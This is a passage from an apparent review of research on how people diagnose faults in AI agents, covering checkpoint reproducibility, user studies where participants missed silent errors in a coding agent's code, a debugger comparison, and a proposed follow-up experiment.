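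It can also be hard to restart an agent from exactly the same point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in simulated runs where tools failed at random, then restored each point several times. Copies of the same point always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The researchers had not saved the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once they did, every copy matched the original.

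An operator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The problem did not change any run's final score in this experiment, but a fixed script chose the actions instead of a model, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that another company hosts, in which case the operator has to rely on averages over many runs. An agent that sends emails or deletes records also needs a safe copy of its environment before anyone runs it 20 times.

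### Studies of people supervising agents

Researchers have only begun to study how people diagnose faults in AI agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on the agents' internal errors or what happened to their output, but not on how developers correct an agent as it works. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners, who found current logs and interfaces hard to use. Some also complained that they could not interrupt a group of agents once it had started.

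The most detailed experiment is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that an automatic check caught in two, and had an error that the check missed in the other two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

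Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent error | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
| The participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
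| The participant produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| The participant recognised the error | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two errors in other ways. In one task, the agent's code for a billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could expose the error. In another five, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. The students in the life-support experiments failed in similar ways.

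Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and about 6 on those where they missed it. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of errors could have produced a different average.

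This experiment tested whether people notice an error in an agent's work, but did not ask them to decide whether the model, the prompt or a tool had caused it. The study in AgentStepper comes closer to that question because the faults lay in the programs around the model. Twelve students and doctoral candidates had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs from the record of a failed run. One was the RepairAgent fault, in which the tool reported a change it had not made. Half used ordinary log files, and the others used a debugger that showed the code changes after each step.

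People with the log files found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for those with the debugger. The debugger made little difference when participants answered general questions about another agent's run, with median scores of 67% and 64%. The debugger may have helped with the RepairAgent bug mainly because it measured the effect of a command directly, as a position sensor on a valve would.

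However, the study is very small. AgentStepper describes the difference as statistically significant for each bug, but each comparison was three people out of five against one out of six. If the debugger had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 20% of the time. Participants also knew that the agent's program contained a bug, so the study cannot show whether they would otherwise have blamed the model.

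*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counts who caught errors in three real experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. The person's catches made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The person repaired only one fault, in the program that connected the agents to the X-ray equipment. The counts leave out errors that nobody caught, so they cannot show how good either the person or the agents were at finding faults.

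The user study for *DiLLS* (2026) did not establish whether participants' diagnoses were right. Participants explored records of agents' behaviour and proposed explanations for failures, but they did not change the system to test those explanations, and the researchers had no agreed correct answers to compare them with.

These studies support the narrow claims that people often miss silent errors in an agent's work while feeling confident, that they often run checks that could not reveal the error, and that they may find faults more easily when they can see what a command changed. None of the studies tested what happens when a tool fails just as a person edits a prompt. The claim that operators of AI agents blame their own edits too readily therefore rests on analogy with nuclear crews and laboratory tasks, as do the claims that they hold on to this explanation and that a chance recovery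 after they restore an old prompt convinces them of it. The swap test does not depend on the analogy, because its logic is the same whoever runs it.

To test the analogy, researchers could give every participant an agent whose search tool starts returning outdated results, and randomly choose half of them to edit the prompt just beforehand. If people overlook a hidden fault because they blame a visible action, those who made the edit should be slower to check the search results. Another group would need to make an edit that did cause the trouble. Without this group, the researchers could not tell whether participants who blamed the edit were using poor judgement or following a habit that usually works.
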